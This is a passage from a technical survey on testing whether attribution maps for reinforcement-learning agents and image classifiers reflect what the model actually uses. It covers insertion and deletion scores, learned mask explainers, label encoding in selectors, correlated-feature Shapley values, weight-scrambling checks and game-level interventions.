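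In that experiment on mask size, raising the target area from 0.1 to 0.4 also reduced sparseness from 79.0 to 48.1 but left insertion at 57.0 and deletion at 19.5. Neither of those two scores reflects the difference, which would be clear to someone looking at the maps.

The same thing happens with image classifiers. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares a tight mask over a digit with a much larger one that includes features the classifier clearly doesn't use. Their insertion scores were 0.981 and 0.986, and their deletion scores were identical. The paper proposes a score that subtracts a penalty for size, which gives the tight mask 0.617 and the large one −0.019. In experiments on networks that label every pixel of an image, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that insertion tends to favour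 broader maps, so it doesn't base rankings on insertion alone.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reports that the results also depend on how large a piece of the image the tester changes at each step, and on whether the tester tracks the probability of the predicted class or the correct one. A policy usually has no correct action to track, which removes the second source of disagreement.

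### What people thought of the maps

Zuo and colleagues also showed VisionMask's maps to 63 people. Each participant saw nine decisions, three each from Mario, Enduro and Seaquest, and answered yes or no when asked whether the map's explanation was reasonable and matched their own understanding. Zuo and colleagues report that over 89% found the maps helpful.

The participants saw only VisionMask's maps, so the study doesn't compare it with other methods. People might have approved of SARFA's maps just as often. Their approval also doesn't show that the maps are accurate, because a map that highlights the enemy in front of Mario will seem reasonable to most players whether or not the policy reacts to that enemy. The earlier studies by Iyer and colleagues and by Puri and colleagues gave participants tasks with right and wrong answers, and some of the maps did much worse.

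### Agents that see only the mask

Shi and colleagues compared SSINet with older methods in a different way. They trained new agents that could see only the pixels a given method had marked, and measured the points those agents earned. If a method discards something important for the game, an agent trained on its masks should do badly. The rivals were Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method and a method that scores pixels by the network's gradients. Yang and colleagues later published a table of the same kind with a column for RL-in-RL:

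| Game | SSINet | Blurring patches | Gradients | RL-in-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 | 2,802 |
| Seaquest | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 | 2,561 |
| Space Invaders | 740 | 563 | 298 | 738 |

Agents trained on SSINet's masks earned 29% to 58% more than agents trained on the blurring method's maps. Each figure is an average over five training runs. The table doesn't include the spread between runs, which matters because returns in Atari games can vary a lot from one run to the next. It also has no agent trained on full frames, so it doesn't show how much any of the masks lowered returns.

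The RL-in-RL table evidently reuses Shi and colleagues' results for the older methods, so only one experiment supports SSINet's lead over blurring. All nine figures match to the second decimal, and the two papers share several authors. The column Yang and colleagues added for their own method shows that matching rewards works about as well as matching actions on this test. They interpret it similarly and write that they didn't set out to "beat" action matching.

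The agents in this test learn from scratch, so their returns show whether a mask keeps enough information to learn the game. Even a solid result would not show whether the mask marks the information the original policy used, which may be different. For example, an Enduro agent might steer by the edge of the road and ignore the other cars. A mask that marked both the edge and the cars would be a worse explanation of that agent than a mask of the edge alone, but a new agent would probably learn more from it.

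A mask can also pass on information through its shape. SSINet computes each mask from the full frame, using the trained policy's own encoder. If the mask brightens in one spot whenever the policy is about to steer left, a new agent could learn to steer left from the bright spot, regardless of the pixels beneath it. Perturbation maps can leak information too, since they also come from the trained policy, but they aren't trained to make the masked frame useful.

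The original driving policy earned higher returns on frames masked by SSINet, which is a reason to doubt the masks as attributions. The masks removed something that was affecting the policy, perhaps a distraction in the background, and an accurate attribution would have included it. Shi and colleagues instead count the higher returns in the masks' favour.

### Training an explainer on the score itself

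If insertion and deletion are the accepted tests, a researcher could train an explainer to do well on them. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel did so for image classifiers in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. The insertion area for an image x with d pixels is the average

$$A = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f_c(x_{k})$$

where x_k is the image with only the k highest-scoring pixels kept, and f_c is the classifier's probability for the class it originally chose. Computing every term would take as many queries as there are pixels. But the average over a few random values of k is an unbiased estimate of A, and their method, Ra-NEM, draws six for each training image. It adds random noise to the explainer's scores, keeps the top k pixels, fills in the rest with black, blur or noise, and adjusts the explainer to raise f_c. Choosing the top k is an abrupt step with no useful gradient, so the backward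 pass uses a smooth approximation.

Møller and colleagues compared Ra-NEM with other methods, including RISE, on four classifiers and 1,000 images. They scored each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 and RISE 0.422. The size of the lead depended on what replaced the hidden pixels. On one classifier, Ra-NEM led by 0.20 with black and 0.06 with blur.

Because the explainer was trained on this score, the score is no longer independent evidence that the explainer found the right pixels. It is still useful for showing that, on new images, the top-ranked pixels quickly restore the classifier's output, but only for these particular replacements.

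The two hazard sensors show what such a score can miss. Add a third sensor, C, that has no effect, and compare two rankings:

| Ranking | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| A, C, B | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Both rows have perfect insertion scores because sensor A alone restores the full probability of braking. However, the second ranking puts a useless sensor above B, which could trigger the brakes by itself. Deletion exposes this mistake because the vehicle keeps braking until B is also removed. Ra-NEM's loss is calculated only by keeping the highest-ranked pixels, never by removing them first. Noise during training may move B up the ranking somewhat, but the objective doesn't require it.

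Some evidence suggests that Ra-NEM's maps also do well on tests they weren't trained for. Møller and colleagues blacked out pixels in ranked order until the classifier changed its answer. On one classifier, this took 17% of the image with Ra-NEM's ranking and 24% with RISE's. On another, it took 21% with Ra-NEM's and 44% with RISE's. Ra-NEM's loss doesn't include this test of dependence, although black was one of the replacements used in training. The maps also changed almost completely when the researchers scrambled the classifier's weights, as they should if they reflect what the classifier learned.

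Training on the score didn't guarantee the best score either. On VGG16, an older classifier, Ra-NEM came fifth, 0.139 behind the winner, RISE. Møller and colleagues suspect this is because Ra-NEM only predicts each map and sometimes marks the wrong area.

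## Why can a highlighted feature be one the policy does not depend on?

A map can highlight an irrelevant feature because the explainer made a wrong prediction, but it can also do so when the method works as designed. The policy may react to whatever fills a hidden region, the outline of a mask can carry information, and some scores give a feature credit just for being correlated with another.

### Reactions to the replacement

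Suppose a vehicle's policy receives the cabin temperature along with its hazard readings. During training the temperature stayed between 10 and 30 degrees, and within that range it has no effect on braking. A researcher removes the temperature by replacing it with 0. The network was never trained on that value, and the probability of braking happens to fall from 0.9 to 0.5. The temperature therefore gets an importance score of 0.4, although no temperature in the training range would have changed the braking.

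The altered state is an off-distribution input, unlike any in the policy's training data. The policy does strictly depend on the temperature, because changing it changed the output, but the score is misleading as an account of the decision the vehicle made on the road. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) makes a similar distinction. Impossible inputs are not much of a problem for someone who only wants to trace a model's decision boundary, and regulators may want to know how a model handles them, but they can distort an explanation of the whole system.

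Both families of method have this problem. Perturbation methods query the policy on altered states for every map, and the earlier results with black and grey patches show how much the replacement can change the outcome. Learned masks have the problem because they are trained on masked states, and their intermediate values add another form of it. A mask value of 0.5 over an enemy leaves it half-transparent, which the game never draws. Even a realistic frame can be inconsistent with the frames before it. For example, blurring the ball in only the latest frame makes it vanish in mid-flight.

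One remedy is realistic infilling, which replaces a hidden region with plausible content. Zuo and colleagues did this by hand for VisionMask, choosing game backgrounds as the fill. For a street scene, a generative model would have to complete the picture, and its mistakes would affect the scores.

Another remedy is to train the network on masked inputs from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first is agreement, which means that the scores predict the effect of intervening on the model, within a stated tolerance. The second is validity, which means that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs that define the scores. Zeros, random words and arbitrary masks usually fail the validity condition, so the measured effect reflects how the model extrapolates.

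Madsen and colleagues' language model, Steerling-8B, meets the validity condition for its input scores because it was trained on masked text. In training, a mask symbol replaces a random share of the words or word fragments in each text, and the model has to restore them. To measure a word's influence, the researchers replace it with the same symbol, so the model receives a familiar kind of input. Even when the validity condition is met, masking one of two redundant words could leave the output unchanged.

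A policy trained partly on masked frames would have the same advantage, but this doesn't help explain an existing policy. Beechey and colleagues point out that an agent has no reason to treat a placeholder as "unknown" unless its training included placeholders. Retraining produces a different policy, which may depend on different features. If any feature can be missing, a policy does better by learning to use several, including some that the original ignored.

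A surrogate avoids retraining the policy. For FastSHAP, Jethani and colleagues left the original classifier f alone and trained a second network g to reproduce its output from partial inputs:

$$L(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,C}\bigl[D_{KL}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,g_\beta(x_C)\bigr)\bigr]$$

C is a random set of features to keep, and x_C is the input with the other features replaced by a mask value. The original network only processes complete inputs. FastSVERL's characteristic model applies the same idea to policies. The drawback is that the scores reflect what the surrogate can infer from partial information. When features are correlated, this differs from what the policy uses.

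An explainer can learn Shapley values accurately even when those values come from unrealistic inputs. On the bank-marketing data, Jethani and colleagues trained FastSHAP with unknown features handled by the surrogate, replaced with values drawn independently of the known features, or replaced with fixed averages. FastSHAP kept its large advantage over sampling methods in all three cases.

### A code in the choice of features

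Some explainers for classifiers train two networks together. A selector sees the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor names the class from those features alone. Training adjusts both networks to improve the predictor's accuracy. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the pair can predict accurately without selecting anything relevant, because the selector can encode the class in which features it picks.

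Suppose a frame contains a ball and three corners that are always black. The right action depends on where the ball is, and the selector can keep only one feature.

| Position of the ball | Feature the selector keeps | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Corner 1 | Move left |
| Middle | Corner 2 | Stay |
| Right | Corner 3 | Move right |

The predictor is right every time, although it never receives the ball. Every map highlights a pixel in an empty corner, and this is the only pixel the predictor receives. The pixel is always black, so its value is useless, but the predictor can infer the answer from its location.

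Jethani and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the input fully determines the class, there are no more classes than features, and the objective penalizes each feature kept, then the best solution keeps at most one feature. The method L2X came close to this on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Its predictor classified 96.0% of the digits correctly from a single pixel per image, compared with 97.8% for a classifier given whole images.

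Their test for such codes, EVAL-X, trains a new predictor on images with random masks, which keep or hide each feature with equal probability. The pattern of kept features is then unrelated to the digit, so the predictor can learn only from the features' values. In the ball example, it could only guess from a black corner and would be right a third of the time. Their explainer, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random masks. Because this predictor never adapts to the selector, training does not reward the selector for using a code.

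| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE, another jointly trained method | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Retraining a predictor on the explainer's own masks would not have exposed the problem, because the new predictor could learn the code too. Shi and colleagues' test, which trained agents on SSINet's masked frames, has the same weakness.

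On three artificial datasets whose relevant features were known, 2.6% to 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.1% to 3.1% for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that REAL-X's predictor work with random selections.

In these datasets, a control-flow feature determines which of two formulas produces the label, and so which other features matter. INVASE's selections were cleaner, but they included this feature in only 38% to 47% of cases, while REAL-X's always included it. A jointly trained selector can omit it because selecting one formula's inputs already signals to the predictor which formula applies.

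Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define such codes precisely in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes the label if knowing which features it chose helps predict the label even when those features' values are already known. In one of their examples, the features a, b and c are independent, and each is on half the time. The label matches a with probability 0.9 if c is on, and matches b with probability 0.9 if c is off. An explanation shows a when c is on and b when c is off.

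Suppose the explanation shows that a is on. Given only this value, the label is on with probability 0.7, because a matters only half the time. But the choice to show a also reveals that c is on, which raises the probability to 0.9 even though the explanation never shows c.

EVAL-X detects this only partly. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score contains no code. However, if explanations may show only one feature, the encoding explanation scores higher than one that always shows c. Their test, STRIPE-X, also accounts for how much the choice of features reveals. They prove that it ranks every explanation without a code above every explanation with one.

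A high EVAL-X score can also come from features that tend to accompany an answer. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built ten-word explanations for a classifier of film reviews by picking words typical of the predicted label, without checking whether the classifier used them. These explanations reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X. A map of a Mario frame could similarly highlight whatever usually accompanies a jump, whether or not the policy depends on it.

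### Mask shapes and a frozen policy

SSINet and VisionMask explain a frozen policy, which can't learn to decode an action from the mask. A black pixel in corner 1 would make the policy choose left only if it already responded to that pixel that way. The L2X result therefore doesn't carry over directly. But the explainer still sees the whole state, and training still favours any mask that leads to the right action, which takes fewer than three bits to specify when there are seven actions.

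A mask can introduce a misleading cue only by forming a shape the policy already responds to. Suppose a driving policy follows white lines, and a pale, blank wall beside the road has no effect on its steering. A mask that keeps a thin diagonal strip of the wall and turns the rest of the frame black creates a bright stripe much like a lane line, and the policy steers along it. If this happens to match the original steering, the mask gets a low loss. The map then highlights the wall, even though the policy responded to a stripe that the mask created.

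Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph of a cat that a classifier no longer recognised under an almost invisible mask. This shows that masks can strongly affect a frozen network, but not that explainers for policies often produce misleading shapes. Jethani and colleagues tested only explainers that come with a predictor trained on masked inputs, and they objected to using the original network mainly because masked images are off-distribution.

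A frozen policy can also make a nearly empty mask look sufficient. If the policy drives straight ahead when the frame is black, an empty mask matches its action on every frame where it drives straight ahead, even if that action depended on the whole road. Similarly, BASE-X, a jointly trained method that Jethani and colleagues built for comparison, encoded the digits 1 and 7 by keeping few pixels or none.

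Varying the replacement at random, as Dabkowski and Gal did, makes false shapes harder to use. A strip of pale wall on a pale background no longer looks like a line. Coarse or smooth masks also rule out fine shapes, though they limit how precisely the map can mark a real feature. The closest equivalent of REAL-X would train a surrogate to imitate the policy on randomly masked states, then train the explainer against it. Random masks don't depend on the action, so the surrogate would learn to ignore their outlines. But the map would then explain the surrogate, which may not use the same features as the policy.

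Perturbation methods that use fixed patches or random masks don't have this problem, because nothing adjusts the masks to produce a particular action. Methods that search for the best mask in a single state do have it. FastSVERL is a learned explainer, but it avoids the problem because the policy never acts on a mask that the explainer has chosen.

### Credit for a correlated feature

Suppose a vehicle has a hazard sensor, feature 1, and a dashboard lamp, feature 3, that repeats the sensor's reading. Feature 2 is an unrelated clock. The sensor and the lamp agree in every state the vehicle visits, and each is on half the time. The policy uses only the sensor, braking with probability 0.9 if it is on and 0.1 if it is off. The sensor and the lamp are both on now.

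The Shapley values depend on how the calculation fills in a feature that the policy supposedly doesn't know:

| Known features | Average over matching visited states | Unknown features set independently |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sensor only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lamp only | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Shapley value of the sensor** | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Shapley value of the lamp** | 0.2 | 0 |

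The methods disagree in the row where only the lamp is known. In every visited state with the lamp on, the sensor is on too, so the average braking probability is 0.9. Setting the sensor independently turns it on half the time, so the average is 0.5. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

The lamp's score of 0.2 differs from the credit that the two redundant hazard sensors shared earlier, because that policy responded to both sensors. Here, the vehicle would brake exactly as before if someone cut the wire to the lamp.

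SVERL mainly averages over visited states, so its behaviour scores depend only on which states the agent visits and what it does there. A policy that used only the lamp, or one that used both features, would visit the same states, take the same actions and receive the same scores. More data or a better explainer couldn't distinguish the three policies, because the scores being estimated are the same for all three.

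The same effect explains the equal scores in the road-sign example. Beechey and colleagues describe a vehicle that follows the arrow on each sign and doesn't use the distance. However, each distance appears with only one arrow in the two states the vehicle visits. Setting the features independently would give 0.5 to the arrow and 0 to the distance.

The same would happen with the Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle. The paddle and the ball move almost together, so averaging over visited states would split the credit between them in much the same way whichever one the network used. So these scores are poorly suited to finding that kind of shortcut.

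Beechey and colleagues defend their choice by pointing out that giving features independent values can create states that don't exist. If the lamp always repeats the sensor, the policy has never received a state where only one of them is on. They argue that a change in the policy's output for such a state has no clear interpretation. They also argue that neural networks tend to use every input to some degree, so a feature with exactly no effect is rare outside contrived examples.

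The second argument doesn't justify the lamp's score. If the network gave the lamp a tiny weight, drawing feature values independently would give it a tiny score, but averaging over visited states would still give it half the credit. The argument about impossible states is stronger, though it applies to some features more than others. A lamp can burn out while its sensor still works, and an engineer may well want to know what the policy would do then, but a Mastermind board whose clues contradict every possible code will never come up.

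In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. They used a survey of 25,535 people to train a model to predict deaths, with age, income, blood pressure and waist size as inputs, but not body mass index. When they included body mass index among the features to explain, averaging over people with matching values gave it credit because it correlates with the features the model does use. They note that this could help reveal when a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its designers left out.

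Two further experiments favoured opposite choices. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features in a model that predicts loan defaults, then replaced up to ten of the highest-ranked with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from independent values. A rejected applicant needs this ranking, because changing a feature that the model ignores does not lower the predicted risk. In the other experiment, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. Scores that account for correlation found more of those 40 genes, because a sparse model may use one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others.

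The loan applicant's question is closer to asking what a policy causally depends on, and Chen and colleagues consider being true to the model the best choice for most explanations of AI systems. The gene experiment is closer to asking what information in the state goes with an action. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that both choices have serious drawbacks, since one requires a model of how the features are related and the other produces off-distribution inputs. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes reporting the model's use of a feature separately from the effect of correlations. This would show that all of the lamp's credit comes from its correlation with the sensor.

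Correlation also limits realistic infilling. If a method hides the sensor and fills in its value from the lamp, the filled-in value is still "on" and braking doesn't change. Hiding the lamp doesn't change braking either, so both features score 0 even though the policy depends on the sensor. An infill that ignores the lamp would reveal this dependence, but only by creating the mismatch between sensor and lamp that realistic infilling is meant to avoid.

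### Mistakes by the explainer

A learned explainer's map is only a prediction, and an ordinary map doesn't show when that prediction is poor. Mistakes are most likely in unfamiliar states.

Suppose nearly all the braking in an explainer's training frames was for a car ahead. If the policy later brakes for a sheet of plastic blowing across the road while a car ahead is also in view, the explainer may well mark the car, because marking it nearly always worked in training. Marking the yellow line in Duckietown may have been a similar mistake.

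The guarantee that Beechey and Şimşek prove for FastSVERL covers only states the policy visits, and the training loss weights each state by how often the policy visits it. A low average error can also hide a failure in a rare state. In the smallest Mastermind game, an average squared error of 0.01 could mean perfect scores in 52 of the 53 states and an error of about 0.7 for every feature in the last one, though nothing suggests that this happened.

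People are most likely to ask for an explanation after something unusual, such as a crash, but a learned explainer has the fewest training examples of such events. Training can give rare states more weight. In the earlier example of 50 pedestrian frames among 50,000, counting each of them 100 times would raise their share of the training examples from 0.1% to about 9%. This works only for events that someone has anticipated and recorded. For other events, perturbing the state directly is safer, although the policy's response to an altered version of an unusual scene can be hard to interpret.

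An explainer can also fail by barely responding to its input. On MNIST, INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attributed to poor optimisation with so many features. In a game where the important objects usually appear in the same places, a nearly fixed map could look reasonable in most frames.

The explainer's design also biases it towards tidy outlines. SSINet and VisionMask both use segmentation networks, which were designed to trace whole objects. If a policy responds only to the front edge of a car, the explainer may highlight the entire car. It may also miss a few isolated pixels, like the ones Greydanus and colleagues planted at the top of their frames. Penalties for rough masks strengthen this bias. People find the resulting masks easy to read, which makes the extra pixels more convincing.

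An experiment with image classifiers shows how unreliable tidiness is as a guide. Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP with KernelSHAP-S, a version of KernelSHAP that also uses a surrogate trained on masked images. FastSHAP's maps neatly marked the main object, while those from KernelSHAP-S looked noisy. The table gives the areas under the accuracy curves as they restored or removed the highest-scoring regions:

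| Test | Images | FastSHAP | KernelSHAP-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring regions (higher is better) | CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Restoring regions (higher is better) | Imagenette | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Removing regions (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Removing regions (lower is better) | Imagenette | 0.51 | 0.61 |

FastSHAP's tidy maps were better at finding regions whose removal destroys the classifier's answer. The noisy maps were better at finding regions that restore it, even though someone choosing by eye would have picked FastSHAP for that task too.

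## How can an attribution be checked against what the policy really uses?

A tidy attribution map that marks what a person would have looked at doesn't necessarily show what the policy uses, although people tend to trust such maps. A check has to compare the map with an expert's opinion, the map from a scrambled copy of the network, the policy's response to a changed game, or a dependence that researchers planted in the agent. These comparisons differ widely in how much they can establish about what the policy uses.

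### Agreement with people

Puri and colleagues, who developed SARFA, recorded which pieces human experts considered important in a set of chess puzzles and compared them with the pieces that saliency maps marked. Huber and colleagues object that this measures how well the maps agree with human reasoning, which may differ from the agent's.

Shi and colleagues applied the same kind of test to a learned explainer, SSINet, by scoring its masks against lane lines they had marked by hand. In their list of symbols, they put the word "true" in quotation marks when defining the relevant features. That caution was justified, because one of the lines they marked was the yellow centre line, which Yang and colleagues later removed from the same simulator with almost no effect on their own policy's return. The scoring would have favoured a mask that kept the yellow line, whether or not the policy needed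 it.

Scoring maps against human judgment can also penalize an accurate map. Most people would mark the ball as important in a frame of Pong. If the agent follows the opponent's paddle instead, an accurate map would highlight the paddle and get a low score.

Experts can infer more about what a policy uses when it is known to play well. Suppose an expert knows that removing a certain rook changes the best move. If the engine finds the best move both with and without the rook, its choice must depend on the rook. But someone has to run the engine on both positions to check this, and the difference between its two moves then shows the dependence without the expert.

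### Scrambling the network's weights

An attribution map that reflects what a policy has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check for image classifiers in 2018. Huber and colleagues applied it to five perturbation methods: RISE, LIME, SARFA, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, and occlusion, which covers one square patch at a time. The agents were deep Q-networks trained on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite.

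The procedure replaces the weights of the output layer with random numbers, then those of the layer before it, and so on back to the input. After each step, Huber and colleagues made new maps for 1,000 states per game and compared them with the originals using three similarity measures, based on the order of the pixels, local patterns and the direction of edges. Pairs of unrelated random maps scored between about 0.01 and 0.04. They also compared each original with an inverted copy of the new map and kept the higher similarity, so that a method couldn't pass just by swapping bright and dark.

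Most of the methods passed. The exception was the blurring method, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer turns the features extracted from the frame into a value for each action.

To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Using black circles instead of blur made hardly any difference. Scoring each patch by the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, instead of the squared change in all the Q-values, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. They conclude that the original formula fails because it takes every action into account.

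A small invented network shows how this can happen. It has two units in its last hidden layer and two actions, and every output weight is either 1 or −1. The weights for the chosen action are (1, 1) after training and (1, −1) after scrambling.

| Blurred patch | Change in the two hidden units | Squared-change score, before and after scrambling | Drop in chosen Q-value, trained | Drop in chosen Q-value, scrambled |
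|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3, 0 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0, −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0, +2 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

The squared score ranks the patches A, C, B whatever the signs of the weights, because it measures how much each patch disturbs the hidden layer but not how the output layer uses that disturbance. The drop in the chosen Q-value keeps its sign, so its ranking changes from A, B, C to A, C, B when the signs of the weights change. Real networks have many more units, with weights of different sizes, but similar averaging occurs when the score sums squared changes over several actions.

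LIME's maps also remained highly similar on the edge-based measure. Huber and colleagues think this is probably harmless. LIME divides a frame into the same superpixels whatever the network's weights are, so the borders between superpixels stay in place even when their scores change completely.

The check can detect a map that ignores part of the network, but it can't confirm that a map marks the right features. The corrected blurring score, which is the same quantity that Iyer and colleagues used for objects, passes the check but still gives credit to a feature that raises the value of every action equally.

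### The same check for a learned explainer

A learned explainer has its own weights, so scrambling the policy's weights may not affect it. VisionMask shares no weights with the policy, so its masks for each frame would stay the same, and the scrambled policy could only change which action's mask the user looks at. VisionMask would therefore fail this test, but the failure would show only that it was trained for a different policy.

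SSINet would give a more confusing result. Scrambling the policy's action predictor would leave SSINet's masks unchanged. Scrambling the feature extractor, which SSINet also uses as its encoder, would send meaningless input to the decoder and probably ruin the masks, so SSINet would pass that part of the check because it had stopped working.

A fair version of this test has to train a new explainer for each scrambled policy. Researchers would keep the recorded frames the same, so that differences in play don't affect the comparison, and recompute the actions or logits that the explainer is meant to preserve. They would also need to train several explainers for the original policy from different random starting points. If two of those disagree, a similar disagreement after scrambling can't be attributed to the scrambling.

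The most worrying result would be a retrained explainer that still neatly outlines the ball and paddles for a policy with random weights. That would suggest the outlines come from the segmentation network or from the penalties on size and roughness. A policy with random weights might also choose the same action in every frame, in which case the correct mask is empty. VisionMask would probably still mark something, because its area loss pulls the mask towards a target size.

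This version takes a lot of compute. A policy with five layers needs five extra explainers, and training them takes 15 million forward passes under the assumptions used earlier for Atari, not counting the repeated runs on the original policy. Møller and colleagues scrambled the weights when they tested their learned explainer for image classifiers, and its maps changed almost completely. Huber and colleagues tested only perturbation methods.

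### Scores from altered states

Insertion and deletion scores come closer to measuring what a policy uses, because they record its output as features appear or disappear. Huber and colleagues used insertion to separate two things that a Q-value combines: how good the state is, and how much better the chosen action is than the others. They measured the second with an estimate of the advantage,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

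which subtracts the average Q-value over all the available actions, 𝒜. These are the average results when they restored pixels to a black frame, with higher scores better:

| Method | Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value | Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | Frostbite, Q-value | Frostbite, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 1.23 | 5.65 | 0.59 |
| SARFA with black circles | 0.83 | 1.70 | 1.53 | 1.22 |
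| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 2.40 | 0.25 |
| Blurring patches | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

Occlusion was best at finding what supports the Q-value, and SARFA was best at finding what supports the choice of action. SARFA also led on advantage in Space Invaders, but versions of LIME did better on most measures in Breakout. When the test started from random pixels instead of black ones, random maps had the highest average advantage score in Frostbite and Space Invaders, though the gaps were much smaller than the variation between states.

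Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings for the methods and chose among them by insertion scores on ten game states. This gives each method a fair chance, but it also means the methods were tuned to the same kind of test that was used to score them.

Xiong and colleagues built XRL-Bench to make such comparisons routine. It supplies trained agents and recorded data for six games. Four describe the state as a list of numbers (Cart Pole, Lunar Lander, Flappy Bird and Dunk City Dynasty), and two use images (Breakout and Pong). Seven explainers work on the lists, and five, including SARFA and the blurring method, work on the images. None of them is a network trained to produce masks. The closest to a learned explainer is TabularSHAP, whose decision trees imitate the policy.

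The benchmark has five scores. Two replace the most or least important features with a reference value, such as zero, and record how often the policy keeps its action. Two add a little random noise to those features and measure how far the policy's output moves. The last measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The results below are for Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart:

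| Explainer | Same action, top features zeroed (lower is better) | Same action, bottom features zeroed (higher is better) | Output change, noise on top features (higher is better) | Output change, noise on bottom features (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 |
| LIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

TabularSHAP has the best results when features are set to zero. When they receive noise instead, the features it rates as unimportant affect the policy more than those it rates as important. LIME shows the reverse pattern. Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's weaker results to the unpredictable effects of noise, but setting features to zero may also be part of the problem. In Cart Pole, zero means a centred cart, an upright pole or no movement, so setting a feature to zero gives the policy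 a specific reading that indicates stability instead of removing information.

Neither pair of scores can show which explainer is right, because nobody knows in advance what the Cart Pole agent uses. XRL-Bench makes results easy to reproduce, but it has no agent whose dependence is known, so it can't test the scores themselves.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey and colleagues first looked at how researchers used saliency maps. Of the 90 papers they examined, 11 used the maps as evidence for claims about an agent, with 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only 3 claims, and for one of those the evidence was more saliency maps from other runs of the game.

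Some of the claims could not be tested. One paper described a diver in a submarine game as "misunderstood as an enemy", and it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove this. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a fixed form: a certain object is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. Researchers can then turn each part into a prediction about what happens when the game changes.

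Atrey and colleagues made the changes with Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object. The game then draws the new frame, whereas blurring or blackening a patch produces a picture the game would never draw. Changing one thing in the game can also change others, which they call a fat-hand intervention. For example, moving the agent also changes its distance from every enemy.

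The first case was a famous claim about Breakout. Strong agents often knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks, so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, the highlighted area should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways.

The saliency at the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Neither moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks nor mirroring the scene restored the original pattern. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the saliency depends heavily on location, so the map doesn't support a general claim about tunnels.

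The map may still have been accurate. A network can learn to respond to a tunnel in one part of the wall and ignore the same tunnel elsewhere, and an accurate map of that network would change when the tunnel moves. Huber and colleagues similarly object that when a claim fails, it is unclear whether the map was faulty or people misread it. To find out which, a researcher would also have to record how the policy's actions change when the tunnel moves.

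The second case comes closer to this. In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to where it was in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways:

| Change to the displayed score | Details |
|---|---|
| Occasional reset | Set to 0 every 5 to 20 steps |
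| Random jumps | Set to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Fixed | Held at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game |
| Counting down | Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 at each step |

They followed 50 samples of each for 1,000 steps. The agent's rewards changed in every case, usually because it died early. But the saliency of the display followed almost the same course as in a normal game. Changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27), and only one of these correlations was statistically significant. Gradient maps and blurred-patch maps showed similar trends.

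These results count only partly against the maps. Altering the score display changed how the agent played, so its behaviour depends on the display, as the maps indicated. The maps did not show how the agent uses the score, or how badly a particular change would harm the agent's play. Some of the harm may also have come from unfamiliar frames, since the score never counts down from 3,000 in normal play.

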